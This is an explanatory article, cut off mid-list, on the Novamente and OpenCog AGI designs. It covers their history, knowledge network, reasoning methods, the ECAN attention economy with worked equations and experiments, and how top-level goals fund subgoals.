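# Goals, attention and self-modification in the Novamente and OpenCog AI designs

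## What were Novamente and OpenCog, and what is a utility function?

Novamente and OpenCog are two software designs for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle a wide and open range of problems instead of one narrow task. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician turned AI entrepreneur, led both. Novamente was a private company's system, begun in 2001. OpenCog grew out of it in 2008 as open-source software, and work on a rebuilt version, Hyperon, continues in 2026. Both designs store the system's knowledge in one large network that several reasoning and learning methods work on. The same network stores the system's goals as explicit entries.

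A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, so that an agent can rank its options. The idea comes from decision theory, not from either project. Much of the theory about AI risk describes an advanced AI as an agent that maximizes such a function. Goertzel doubted that a real general intelligence would behave that way.

### From Webmind to Hyperon

The history of Novamente and OpenCog begins with Webmind, a New York startup where Goertzel was chief technology officer from 1997. Goertzel (2001), in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, described the job as "creating and commercializing the world's first truly intelligent computer program". The seed money covered only a few months, so the six founders planned to fund the program by selling parts of it before it was finished, beginning with one that read the news and predicted financial markets. According to Goertzel's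 CV, the company raised $21 million and had more than 80 scientists and engineers. It closed on April 2, 2001.

Goertzel started Novamente LLC the same year, with some of the same people. The main technical change, described in *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), was to reverse two loops. Webmind cycled through many small software agents, each of which carried out its own share of the thinking. Novamente put all the knowledge in one shared store and cycled through the thinking processes, running each over the store. This arrangement suits ordinary computers better because they keep memory and processor separate. The company supported itself largely through consulting contracts, more than twenty by Goertzel's count, including one for intelligent dogs in virtual worlds.

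In 2008 Novamente released significant parts of its code as OpenCog. That March, Hart and Goertzel (2008) presented the framework in *OpenCog* at the first conference on AGI, in Memphis. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was an early backer. In early 2009 OpenCog's home page, *The Open Cognition Project*, listed the institute as "founding sponsor and major contributor of funding", alongside Novamente, which supplied staff. From January 2008 the institute paid for one full-time engineer, Gustavo Gama, and one part-time AI developer, Joel Pitt. Goertzel also held the title of Director of Research at the institute.

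The institute's support for OpenCog was slightly odd, because its researchers were also Goertzel's main opponents on AI risk. They held that an advanced AI would be dangerous unless its builders first worked out how to make it "Friendly", that is, reliably good for humans. Goertzel disagreed, according to a short biography on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Before the institute stopped supporting OpenCog, Pitt co-wrote a paper on OpenCog's attention system under the institute's name, so the institute helped pay for part of the design.

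OpenCog is a framework, something like an operating system for AI programs, that can support many different designs. The AGI design Goertzel wanted to build on it was called OpenCogPrime in 2008 and later CogPrime. Goertzel (2012) gave an overview in *CogPrime*, and a two-volume book of more than a thousand pages, *Engineering General Intelligence*, followed in 2014. Throughout these years, much of the written design had not been implemented. Goertzel described CogPrime as only partially implemented in OpenCog, and had earlier said much the same of Novamente. In an early 2007 talk, Goertzel (2007) placed Novamente at the "infantile stage" of development and hoped for a fully functional artificial infant within about a year, given more funding.

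By around 2020 the developers were having trouble with OpenCog's speed and ease of use. Two of them, Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov, had connected it to a deep-learning library and found it far slower than the neural networks it was meant to work with. The team decided to rebuild almost from scratch. By 2021 the developers had split the most actively maintained parts of the old code into separate projects, and the original OpenCog repository is now marked obsolete. The rebuilt system, Hyperon, keeps the shared network and adds a programming language, MeTTa. A MeTTa program is itself part of the network and can rewrite other parts, including other programs, so self-modification is an ordinary operation in Hyperon.

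The ASI Alliance, a group of blockchain and AI organizations that includes Goertzel's SingularityNET, has since released a first alpha version. Goertzel's *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (2026) describes agents called OmegaClaws, which connect large language models to knowledge graphs built on Hyperon. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel says they are the first product of the Hyperon work that an ordinary person can chat with.

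### The parts of the system, in a hungry dog

In 2007 and 2008 Goertzel's team used a variant of the software, the OpenPetBrain, to control dogs in a virtual world. The dogs learned new behaviors from imitation and reward, answered simple commands, and remembered what they had found while exploring. Goertzel conceded that their intelligence was not closely comparable to a real dog's. Still, a virtual dog makes a convenient example. Suppose one is hungry, with a bowl of kibble in the kitchen and an owner eating chicken at the table. (The numbers that follow are invented.)

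Everything the dog knows is stored in the AtomSpace, a network of nodes and links, both of which are called Atoms. One node stands for chicken, another for food, and a link between them records that chicken is a kind of food. There are also nodes for things the dog perceives, such as a shape on a plate, and for procedures it can carry out, such as barking. A link can join more than two nodes or point to another link, so the network can hold statements about statements, such as "the owner knows that the dog is hungry". The English labels are used here to make the example readable, but most Atoms in a real Novamente system don't match any English word.

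Most Atoms also carry a truth value. Goertzel's *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting* describes the simplest form of this in Novamente as two numbers, a strength, which is a probability, and a weight of evidence. If the dog has barked at the table five times and the owner looked down four of those times, the link from barking to the owner's looking down has a strength of 0.8 but very little evidence behind it. If the owner had looked down 400 times out of 500, the strength would be the same but the weight of evidence would be much greater.

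Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) is the part of the software that draws conclusions from these uncertain links. Suppose an owner who looks down drops some chicken with probability 0.6, while one who keeps eating drops some with probability 0.1. If barking matters only because it gets the owner to look down, ordinary probability theory gives the chance that barking leads to chicken:

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50

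PLN chains many steps of roughly this kind, and each step produces a probability and a confidence. It can reason forward from what the dog knows to what follows, or backward from "get food" to what might bring it about.

The dog may need a trick it has never tried, which it can't find by reasoning about barking. To find new behaviors, the designs include MOSES, a method for evolving programs that Moshe Looks described in a 2006 doctoral thesis. A behavior in Novamente is a small program, such as one that makes the dog bark once, or one that makes it sit, wait for the owner to look, and then raise a paw. MOSES keeps a population of these programs and scores each one, in this example by how often it gets the dog fed in remembered or simulated trials. Unlike evolutionary methods that rely on random mutation alone, it then builds a statistical model of what the better programs have in common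 and uses the model to choose which variants to try next.

The software divides this work among processes called MindAgents, each of which does one kind of job on the shared network. One runs PLN inferences, another executes the procedures the dog has chosen, and another maintains the list of goals that currently look achievable. A Scheduler allocates processor time among them, and an internal economy of artificial money, described in the next section, indicates which Atoms are worth processing.

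The design combined many methods because Goertzel was betting on "cognitive synergy", the idea that each method can help another when it gets stuck. If PLN can't find a way for the dog to get chicken with anything it can already do, MOSES may find a new trick, and PLN can then work out when the trick is likely to succeed. Goertzel thought this close fit between components was the main thing missing from AI. But the claim is about a finished system, and the system running the dogs was far from finished.

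The dog's goal is also an Atom. Ikle', Pitt and colleagues explain in *Economic Attention Networks* that in OpenCog, goals are nodes in the network, actions are procedures that the network indexes, and probabilistic links between them express "the utility of a procedure for achieving a goal". Here "utility" means only usefulness toward one particular goal, whereas decision theorists use the word in a more demanding sense.

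### Utility functions and utility maximizers

In decision theory, a utility function U assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Since an action rarely guarantees its outcome, the agent needs an average, the expected utility. To get it, multiply the utility of each outcome by the probability that the action leads to that outcome, and add up the results:

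EU(action) = sum over all outcomes of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

In this example, the dog has a utility of 10 for chicken, 4 for kibble and 0 for nothing, and it can either bark at the table or walk to the bowl. Barking brings chicken half the time, as calculated in the PLN example, and nothing otherwise. Walking to the bowl always brings kibble.

| Option | Calculation | Expected utility |
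|---|---|---|
| Bark at the table | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 | 5 |
| Walk to the bowl | 1 × 4 | 4 |

An agent that maximizes expected utility barks. If the owner becomes stricter and the chance of chicken falls to 0.3, barking has an expected utility of only 3, and the agent walks to the bowl instead. The two options have equal expected utility when the chance is 0.4. The agent's behavior changes because its estimate of the odds changes, while its preferences stay the same.

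A utility maximizer is an agent whose choices as a whole aim at the highest expected value of one such function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose choices between gambles obey a few consistency rules will behave as if it were maximizing some utility function. Whether a system is a utility maximizer therefore depends on the pattern of its choices, not on whether a utility function or goal is stored in its memory.

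A system can equally well contain goals and fail the test. Give the dog two goals, eating and playing, and no rule for how much chicken a game of fetch is worth. On Monday the dog passes its ball on the way to the table, the goal of playing catches its attention, and it plays. On Tuesday it smells the chicken first, and it eats. It was equally hungry on both days and had the same two options. Any utility function over eating and playing would have to put chicken below the ball on Monday and above it on Tuesday, and no single function can do that. (A tie would permit both choices, but then a slightly better piece of chicken ought to win every time, and for this dog it might not.)

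A standard way to make a utility function fit the dog's choices is to redefine the outcomes to include what the dog had just seen or smelled, so that "chicken after seeing the ball" and "chicken after smelling the chicken" get separate numbers. With enough of these redefinitions, some function will fit any behavior. But the function then no longer predicts anything, and it's hard to see what calling the dog a maximizer tells us. The stronger and more interesting claim is that a reasonably simple and stable function accounts for what the system does.

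Goertzel distinguished a system's explicit goals, which it thinks it is pursuing, from its implicit goals, which it acts as if it were pursuing. Goertzel wanted Novamente to notice its implicit goals and record them as explicit ones. The CogPrime overview comes closer to the language of utility, with Goertzel describing goal-oriented behavior as behavior that "appears like an attempt to maximize some reasonably simple function". But in that account, goal-oriented behavior is one of two forces that govern a mind. The other is self-organization, in which existing patterns in the system give rise to new ones whether or not they serve a goal.

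The designer doubted that utility functions describe real general intelligence, but spent two decades on systems with goals written into their memory and relied heavily on those goals. One of the fourteen key claims for CogPrime is that an AGI with a "commonsensically ethical goal system" and rigorous probabilistic inference should behave more ethically than any human being. A critic could fairly ask whether such a goal system is just a utility function under another name. The answer depends on whether anything in the system added the goals up into a single score, and whether the goals would stay the same once the system could rewrite itself.

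## How did the attention economy decide what the system worked on?

OpenCog's economic attention network (ECAN) gave every Atom a balance of artificial money, and the size of the balance largely decided how much processing the Atom received. Goals are Atoms, so they also held money and could spend it on subgoals and actions. A large balance meant only that the system should work on something soon. It didn't measure how good an outcome would be, so the balances did not add the goals up into a single score for outcomes.

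The economy exists because computing power is scarce. Iklé and colleagues, who published ECAN's equations in 2009, began from Marcus Hutter's mathematical result that very simple programs can reach any level of intelligence if they have enough computing power. On that view, the hard part of building AGI is coping with too little time and memory. If the hungry dog's AtomSpace holds 10,000 Atoms, PLN could try to combine about 50 million pairs, and hardly any of them have to do with chicken.

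### Two currencies and a central bank

ECAN attaches two numbers to every Atom. Short-term importance (STI) determines how much processing the Atom gets now, and long-term importance (LTI) determines whether it stays in memory. An Atom often has a high value for one and a low value for the other. A crumb on the kitchen floor should have high STI for a few seconds but low LTI, since the dog can safely forget it afterward. The vet's office is irrelevant at dinner, so its STI should be low then, but it needs enough LTI to stay in memory.

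The design treats the two numbers as separate currencies. The CogServer, the program that runs the MindAgents, keeps a central bank of both. When an Atom is useful to a MindAgent, the MindAgent sends it a "stimulus", and the bank pays the Atom wages. Important Atoms pay rent to the bank. In the original plan, MindAgents had budgets too. In *Economic Attention Allocation*, the project's record of the feature, a developer with the username ferrouswheel described both Atoms and MindAgents as earning wages and paying rent. The 2009 equations cover only Atoms.

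Atoms with STI above a threshold make up the attentional focus, which serves as the system's working memory. According to Goertzel's *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017), every thinking process was meant to take STI into account when choosing which Atoms to work on.

Money also moves directly between Atoms along HebbianLinks, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that brain cells strengthen their connections when they are active together. A HebbianLink from the Atom for "chicken" to the Atom for "owner" stores the probability that "owner" is in the focus when "chicken" is. An InverseHebbianLink stores the probability that "owner" is not in the focus when "chicken" is.

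### One cycle, with numbers

In each cycle, the basic rule for an Atom's short-term importance is:

new STI = old STI − rent + wages

Suppose an inference about dinner goes well, and the bank pays 100 units to the 10 Atoms involved. Each gets 10. (As printed, the wage formula also splits an equal sum among all the Atoms that got no stimulus, but there are 9,990 of those, so each gets about 0.01.)

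The rent formula is more elaborate. For any Atom with STI above zero:

rent = Rent × max(0, ln(20 × STI / recent maximum STI) / 2)

Rent with a capital letter is a parameter that sets the general level. If the recent maximum is 100 and Rent is 1, the formula gives:

| STI of the Atom | Rent due | Share of its balance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 1.15 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.5% |

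The rent is zero for an Atom whose importance is at or below a twentieth of the maximum. Above that level, each doubling of importance adds 0.35 to the rent, so the most important Atoms lose the most to rent but a smaller share of their importance.

The system adjusts the general level of Rent by dividing the wages it recently paid by the number of Atoms in the focus. If it paid 100 and the focus holds 50 Atoms, Rent becomes 2. An Atom at 50 then owes 2.3. With wages of 10 it rises to 57.7, and without a stimulus it falls to about 47.7. An Atom at 100 that stops earning takes about 19 cycles to drop to half, if the maximum stays the same and we ignore spreading. An Atom's attention therefore fades over a number of cycles after processes stop stimulating it.

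The HebbianLinks change too. Divide the STI of each of the two Atoms by the recent maximum, and multiply the results. The product, which Ikle' and colleagues call the conjunction, is close to 1 only when both Atoms are near the top. Their update formula, slightly rearranged, is:

new link value = old value + conjunction × (ConjDecay − old value)

Another parameter, ConjDecay, sets a ceiling on the link value. If chicken stands at 80 and the owner at 50, the conjunction is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and with ConjDecay at 0.9, a link value of 0.2 rises to 0.48. If the owner's importance then drops to zero while chicken stays at 80, the conjunction is zero and the link keeps its value, although a real estimate of how often the two share the focus should fall. The link value is therefore best read as a record of past association, and only loosely as a probability.

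The system then spreads importance along the links between Atoms. Suppose chicken has an STI of 100, with links of 0.6 to the owner and 0.4 to barking, and the MaxSpread parameter lets an Atom give away at most half of its importance. The system scales the two links down to 0.3 and 0.2. If the lowest STI in the network is zero, 30 units move from chicken to the owner and 20 to barking, leaving chicken with 50. An inverse link reverses the flow.

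Which Atoms spread in a given cycle depends on a decision function. The simple version lets an Atom spread only if it is in the focus. Another version gives each Atom a probability of spreading:

probability = (tanh(shape × (STI − FocusBoundary)) + 1) / 2

This is a smooth S-shaped curve. An Atom at the boundary spreads half the time. With the shape parameter at 0.1, an Atom 10 units above the boundary spreads 88% of the time, and one 10 units below it spreads 12% of the time.

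LTI follows similar rules. At the end of the process, the system forgets a fixed percentage of the links with the lowest LTI, and a separate "Forgetting" process can remove low-LTI Atoms from memory.

In the 2009 equations, an Atom passes on fixed fractions of its balance, and those fractions depend on which Atoms were important together in the past. In the notes to iCog Labs' *metta-attention*, a later rewrite of ECAN, the developers describe spreading as a kind of investment, in which one Atom pays another because it expects the other's activity to bring it more use in turn. The 2009 equations contain no such expectation.

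In *Patterns of Cognition* (2021), Goertzel described more precisely what spreading was meant to achieve. A state of the attention system is a set of Atoms with their STI values, and an action moves some STI from one Atom to a connected one. Dynamic programming, a standard method for finding the best sequence of decisions, could in principle find the best way to move attention around. Goertzel thought this would be "insanely expensive" and called spreading a "crude but cheap approximation" of it. This optimization is therefore only an ideal for ECAN, and the working system never computes it.

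### Why the total stays fixed

STI is a currency in a fairly strict sense, because rent, wages and spreading move it around without creating or destroying any. The controller can inflate or deflate the currency, but Ikle' and colleagues treat that as unusual. The main difference between ECAN and an ordinary attractor neural network, which settles into stable patterns of activity, is that nothing keeps the total activation constant in the attractor network.

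Importance stands for processor time, and conserving it makes it limited in the same way. A processor can run only so many steps per second, so time spent on one Atom is taken from another. If balances could grow freely, a MindAgent that gave out too much stimulus might push thousands of Atoms above the threshold, and being in the focus would do little to set an Atom apart. In ECAN, the extra stimulus drains the bank, which then raises the rent on important Atoms.

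The fixed total includes the bank's reserves, so the amount held by the Atoms can still drift. A tax corrects for this. If 10,000 Atoms together hold 500 units more than the middle of the permitted range, each loses 0.05 units. The 2016 experiments described below suggest that this correction came too late to keep the system steady.

Because attention is scarce, the system tends to neglect whatever it rarely uses, even things that would matter a great deal when needed. These could include the knowledge it needs to repair its own goals.

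### A convergence theorem that leaves out the network

Ikle' and colleagues also studied ECAN as an associative memory, which recovers a whole pattern from a damaged or partial copy. They took as their model the Hopfield network, a simple neural network of on-off units that stores a pattern by strengthening the links between units that are on together. Given a noisy version of the pattern, the network tends to settle into the original. This requires the stored pattern to be a fixed point, which means that the update rules leave it unchanged, and it requires nearby states to move toward that point.

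The 2009 paper includes a theorem that, for a suitable range of S-shaped decision functions, "the ECAN dynamics converge to an attracting fixed point". Ikle' and colleagues prove it by examining the slope of g(f(s)), where f takes an Atom's STI, subtracts rent and adds wages, and g is the S-shaped curve that gives the probability of spreading. The steepest slope of g is half the shape parameter, and f has a slope of 1 or a little less for ordinary settings, so the combined slope stays below 1 when the shape parameter lies between 0 and 2. Convergence then follows from the contraction mapping theorem. Under that theorem, a function has exactly one fixed point if it maps an interval into itself and always brings points closer together, and applying the function repeatedly leads to that point.

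However, ECAN doesn't apply this function repeatedly. If an Atom has an importance of 50 after rent and wages, 10 units above the boundary, and the shape parameter is 0.1, g gives it a 0.88 probability of spreading. Repeating the combined function would treat that probability as the Atom's new importance, but in ECAN its importance would still be near 50, less whatever it gave away.

The proof also treats each Atom in isolation, leaving out the matrix that moves importance along HebbianLinks. The Atoms' paths therefore differ only because of their wages, which depend only on whether each Atom was part of the cue. All the cued Atoms would end up in one state and all the others in a second state, whatever the network had learned. A memory that worked this way would keep any mistake in the cue, because only the links could correct it.

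The coupled network may still converge in practice, because spreading averages importance between connected Atoms and averaging is often stabilizing. But the 2009 theorem covers only one curve, so it shows very little about ECAN. A proof of convergence would have to cover rent, wages and spreading together, and preferably also the slow changes in the links.

### Variant 2: no profit, no loss

Ikle' and colleagues reversed the approach to convergence in a second version of the equations. They first chose a quantity they wanted to shrink, then designed the economy around it.

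AVDIFF is the average, over all Atoms, of the absolute difference between the total an Atom receives in a cycle and the total it pays. Suppose chicken receives 12 and pays 8, the owner receives 3 and pays 7, and the ball receives 5 and pays 5. The differences are 4, 4 and 0, so AVDIFF is about 2.7. Moving 4 units from chicken to the owner would bring AVDIFF to zero, and no Atom would make a profit or a loss.

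Variant 2 does this with taxes and welfare. After collecting rent, it checks whether AVDIFF has gone up. If so, it gives money to the Atoms in deficit, in proportion to their deficits, without putting any of them in surplus. After paying wages, it checks whether AVDIFF has gone down and, if so, taxes the Atoms in surplus. If the deficits or surpluses are too few to absorb the correction, it can cut rents or wages. For spreading, it picks Atoms at random but keeps choosing ones that push AVDIFF back toward its earlier value.

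Two small parameters slightly increase the welfare and the taxes so that AVDIFF falls over time. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that keeps falling as a system runs, such as the energy of a standard Hopfield network. Ikle' and colleagues outlined an argument that AVDIFF is a Lyapunov function, at least on average, but postponed the full proof. They also noted that convergence isn't always desirable. Setting the two parameters to zero removes the requirement for it.

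AVDIFF measures only whether earnings and payments in the attention economy balance. A system that drives it down is in a sense maximizing its negative, which makes that negative look like a utility function. But AVDIFF is zero when no Atom earns or pays anything, and it is also zero when the system attends steadily to the wrong things, so Variant 2 could reach its ideal state while the dog starved.

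### How well it worked as a memory

The memory experiments used the original equations, in OpenCog, with two rules for updating the links. Ikle' and colleagues imprinted a series of on-off patterns by stimulating the Atoms in each, then offered noisy versions as cues. They reported that ECAN's capacity (the number of patterns it could recall with high accuracy) was generally comparable to that of a Hopfield network with the same number of nodes and links. This held only if they tuned the parameters so that each memory could fit inside the attentional focus. They gave no capacity figures and left the detailed results to a later publication, so the comparison is hard to assess.

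The condition about the focus is the more informative result. A pattern in a typical Hopfield experiment involves perhaps 20 to 50% of the units, but Ikle' and colleagues expected OpenCog's memories to be one or two orders of magnitude smaller. In a network of 10,000 Atoms, each memory would then involve between 20 and 500 Atoms, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 in the Hopfield case. A focus large enough for the larger of these memories might be too large to be much use for concentrating.

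A process called map formation was meant to use these patterns. It would look for groups of Atoms that repeatedly became important together and create a new node for each group. PLN could then reason about the group as a single thing. In preliminary tests, the extra nodes also increased the network's memory capacity. For the dog, map formation might eventually group "owner", "table" and "chicken" under a new node that meant something like "dinner time".

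### How well it guided reasoning

The attention economy's more important job was to guide PLN's choice of inferences. At each step, PLN has many possible inferences to choose from. The plan in 2009 was to choose among them at random, with probabilities proportional to the STI of the Atoms involved. Atoms that took part in a useful inference would gain STI, and some of it would spread to related Atoms before PLN chose again.

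Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues (2014), in *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation*, tried this on two standard test problems for Markov Logic Networks (MLNs), a rival method that attaches weights to logical rules. In the "smokes" problem, the system has to estimate who is likely to get cancer from a handful of facts about smoking and friendship. PLN's answers were in the same order as the MLN's, though mostly lower:

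| Person | PLN's probability of cancer | MLN's probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Edward | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Anna | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Bob | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Frank | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The other problem was sorting research papers into categories using their authors and citations. The full version has 15 rules and about 430,000 pieces of evidence, and the team also prepared a version with 1,000. Human raters agree on the category 72% of the time, and both simple statistics and MLNs reach about 66%. Harrigan and colleagues gave no comparable accuracy score for PLN.

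ECAN made little difference on either problem. The team called the results "more educational than successful" and attributed them to the problems having too little irrelevant material. When nearly every fact matters, a system gains nothing from deciding which facts to ignore. They predicted that ECAN would help if the problems included a lot of distracting information.

In *Controlling combinatorial explosion in inference via synergy with nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation*, Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues (2016) tested the prediction on a noisy version of the smokes problem. They added a varying number of random smokers, each with five random associates. The added smoking facts had a strength of 0.2 and the added friendships 0.85. In every cycle, PLN made five inferences and ECAN ran one round of updates. PLN worked forward from the known facts, with no particular question to answer.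 This makes guidance more valuable than in the 2014 smokes test, where PLN worked backward from a question.

The system rewarded surprise. If it concluded that Bob smokes, it compared Bob's probability of smoking with the average for everyone it knew about. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The reward was:

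reward = JSD × 10^JSD

A conclusion with a Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of 0.1 gets a reward of about 0.13, and one with a JSD of 0.5 gets about 1.58, so five times the divergence brings roughly twelve times the reward. The team chose the formula because it seemed to work and left a more principled version for later.

The number of cycles needed to reach the correct conclusions, averaged over 100 runs, rose at very low noise levels but otherwise stayed in about the same range as the noise grew. Without ECAN, PLN failed to find the conclusions once there was any appreciable noise. In principle it would have found them eventually, but there were far too many possible inferences to work through.

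This is the best evidence for ECAN, but it is still quite weak. The noise may have helped in one respect, because the added people were unlikely to smoke, so each of them lowered the average and made a genuine smoker more surprising. In real life, many irrelevant facts are surprising too, and a system that rewards surprise would direct attention to them. The experiment also compared ECAN only with no guidance. A simpler program that ranked Atoms by surprise might have done just as well without the economy's rent, wages or spreading.

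The team also had to fix two problems in the economy that the currency was supposed to prevent. With a fixed STI threshold, the attentional focus sometimes grew so large that inference became slow and noisy, so they capped it at 30 Atoms. The system also behaved erratically because the bank let rent and wages drift far apart before correcting them, so the team rebalanced the two in every cycle. The cap is hard to reconcile with the 2009 memory results, since any memory of more than 30 Atoms would no longer fit in the focus.

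Neither experiment tested whether ECAN directs attention toward the system's goals. In ferrouswheel's description, Atoms earned wages for work that helped OpenCog achieve its goals. The 2009 plan for PLN instead rewarded inferences that made the system more confident of what it knew, and the 2016 system rewarded surprising ones. Both are sensible ways to run a reasoning engine, but a system that attended only to surprising facts might overlook ordinary ones that mattered to its goals.

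*Nonlinear-Dynamical Attention Allocation via Information Geometry* (2011) adapted the natural gradient, a learning method that measures each adjustment by how much it changes the system's behavior, and reported a "dramatic improvement" in ECAN's effectiveness on small examples. In their overview of Hyperon, Goertzel and colleagues also cite a 2018 study of attention during reading among the practical experiments with working memory in the older OpenCog. People who were building the system did most of this work.

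Helgi Páll Helgason, a researcher outside the project, argued in his 2013 doctoral thesis that a general AI needs an attention mechanism, and that most existing AI architectures wrongly assume they will have all the computing resources they need. ECAN's designers had made nearly the same complaint, so this criticism doesn't apply to them. But Helgason also stressed that every real-world task has a time limit, and ECAN looks weaker here because its equations have no term for a deadline. If the owner will finish the chicken in ten seconds, some other process has to detect this and send enough stimulus to the right Atoms in time.

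### From the old code to Hyperon

ECAN was built, unlike some other parts of the OpenCog design. In July 2008, another developer, Linas Vepstas, asked for a description and complained that the wiki page was "utterly opaque". Goertzel replied that he and Joel Pitt were "still working out the quirks". The project later marked the feature as implemented, and OpenCog's *Attention Allocation*, a separate C++ module, contains a working version for the old system.

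Hyperon needed a new implementation of ECAN. In 2023 Goertzel and colleagues still described the port as future work, and planned to include speed and efficiency improvements that had done well in early experiments. iCog Labs has since rewritten ECAN in MeTTa, Hyperon's programming language. An earlier version of iCog Labs' instructions called for a standard release of MeTTa and explained little beyond installation. The newer code runs on PeTTa, a faster, Prolog-based version of MeTTa, and includes tests for individual parts, such as the agent that creates HebbianLinks.

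ECAN is also still part of the plan for Hyperon, whose developer forum lists it as the component for attention and resource allocation. An article that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC carried in December 2025 includes it in PRIMUS, Goertzel's current AGI design for Hyperon. The article describes ECAN as allocating attention "based on utility", but in the published equations an Atom's importance depends on stimulus, rent and its links to other Atoms, and the equations include no function over outcomes.

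The iCog Labs code includes one experiment on a larger body of knowledge. A script converts WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, and ConceptNet, a network of everyday facts, into a form that MeTTa can use, and ECAN then runs on the result. This is a more realistic setting than the small example about smokers and their friends. The project's instructions describe how to run the experiment but give no results.

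## How did top-level goals steer attention and lead to action?

The published tests of ECAN rewarded inferences for being surprising, not for serving a goal. In the full design, the central bank was also to fund a small set of top-level goals, whose money would pay for subgoals and eventually for actions. Goertzel's October 2012 overview of CogPrime sketches this scheme, and *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2* (Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2014) works it out in detail. Goertzel's *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting* had already described nearly the same mechanism for Novamente.

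### A goal as a node, and the rule that links it to action

Almost any Atom that describes a state of the world or of the system can serve as a goal. Its truth value records how far that state currently holds. For the hungry dog, the Atom "the dog is fed" might have a strength of 0.2 before dinner and 0.9 afterward. In the 2014 book, such an Atom becomes a goal by holding promises of payment. The more promises it holds, the more the system treats it as a goal, and it stops being one when they run out.

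A goal also needs a connection to something the system can do. The cognitive schematic provides it:

Context AND Procedure → Goal, with probability p

For the dog, one schematic might be "if the owner is at the table and the dog barks, the dog gets chicken", with a probability of 0.5. Like other links, it also has a weight of evidence.

The format resembles the if-then rules in Soar and ACT-R, two older architectures for modeling thought. But a CogPrime schematic always has an uncertain truth value, and it can be incomplete. For example, the system can store that begging sometimes leads to food and work out later in what context. Goertzel thought the biggest difference was that the schematic holds only part of what the system knows. When the dog considers barking, importance also spreads to whatever the network associates with barking, which affects what the system considers next.

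### Estimating a schematic and filling in its gaps

In the overview, Goertzel divides the system's learning into analysis and synthesis. In analysis, the system estimates the probability of a complete schematic. In synthesis, it starts with an incomplete schematic and looks for the missing part that would make the schematic most probable.

To estimate whether asking Bob for food will work, the dog can search its memory for times when it, or another dog, asked Bob for something. It can also run the scene many times in an internal simulation and count the successes. If Bob has often responded to requests for toys, PLN can infer that he may respond to requests for food, because the two procedures are similar. If Jim resembles Bob, PLN can extend the estimate to Jim. Some analogies require a concept the dog may not have yet. For example, it can infer that Jill likes to play because Jack does,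 but only after it has formed the concept "child".

For synthesis, the method depends on which part is missing:

| Missing part | Main method | Goertzel's example |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | MOSES, or trial runs in simulation | Find a behavior that pleases the owner when there is a ball or stick around and the owner says "fetch" |
| Context | PLN | Begging has worked before, so look for a situation where it should work again, probably with a friendly person |
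| Goal | PLN | Other dogs are often heading toward food, so adopt following them as a subgoal |
| A concept for describing the context | Concept formation | Notice what the mean dogs have in common and form a concept like "pit bull" |

Often the system knows only one of the three parts. If it knows only the goal, it may have to learn the context and the procedure together, which requires PLN and MOSES to work closely with each other. This is one place where the design depends on cognitive synergy.

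Choosing the most probable schematic makes sense when the goal is fixed, but it's a bad way to choose goals, because the most probable schematics have trivial ones. For example, "If the dog is on the rug and stays put, it will be on the rug" is almost certain, so a dog that chose its goals this way would stay on the rug. In CogPrime a new goal has to serve an existing goal, so the system needs at least one goal to begin with.

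### Top-level goals and subgoals

Programmers supply the system's top-level goals, and an immature system can't add, delete or change them. Goertzel wanted to raise and test young AGIs in a robot preschool modeled on human nursery schools. A robot's top-level goals there would be to please the teacher, learn new information and skills, and protect its body. A similar list by Goertzel and colleagues also includes social contact.

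PLN looks for states that tend to precede achieving an existing goal, and treats them as candidate subgoals. One preschool exercise gives the robot the goal of pleasing Hugo and tests whether it can learn that Hugo likes hearing facts it hasn't told him before. If it does, "Tell Hugo something new" becomes a subgoal, which may lead to another, such as finding out something new.

A subgoal should make the goal more likely than it would otherwise be, and the 2014 book describes a type of link that measures this difference. If the dog finds food 60% of the time when it follows other dogs and 10% of the time when it doesn't, following them looks worthwhile. If it finds food 60% of the time either way, following them adds nothing. Without this comparison, anything that is always present when the dog eats, such as the floor, would look like a good subgoal.

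The comparison still can't distinguish a cause from a sign. If the kitchen clock chimes at six and the owner serves dinner a minute later, food is much more likely after a chime, but a dog that learned to set off the clock would not get dinner by doing so. The system could correct the mistake by trying the subgoal and lowering its estimate when no dinner arrived, but the attempt would use some of its limited resources.

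Subgoals also depend on the period over which the system measures success. A robot that wants to please Bob could show him a block tower today, or spend a month studying and surprise him much more later. Showing him the tower is the better choice if the truth value of "Bob is pleased" is an average over the next hour, but studying is better if it is an average over a year. Goertzel and colleagues suggest giving the system separate short-term and long-term versions of such goals. Since each version would have its own money, the choice between the tower and studying would become another competition for attention.

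### Promises of payment

The bank gives each top-level goal some short-term importance (STI), and the amounts set the goals' relative weights. The goals also need enough long-term importance (LTI) to stay in memory, because accidentally deleting them "is considered to be a bad thing", as Goertzel writes in the Novamente paper.

Goals pass this currency to their subgoals indirectly, through promises that the designers called requests for service. A promise of 10 units lets the holder claim 10 units of STI later, unless the issuer cancels it first. The goals and subgoals are Atoms, which don't act themselves, so a MindAgent called GoalAttentionAllocation carries out these transactions for them.

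Promises are useful because planning means keeping several options open while acting on only one or two. If a goal paid for every option in advance, it would split its money among them and might leave none with enough to run. Promises can add up to more than the money that exists, because only the actual payments have to balance. Two rules stop this from getting out of hand:

- If either of two subgoals would be enough, each gets a promise for the full amount. Whichever claims it first gets the money, and the goal cancels the other promise.
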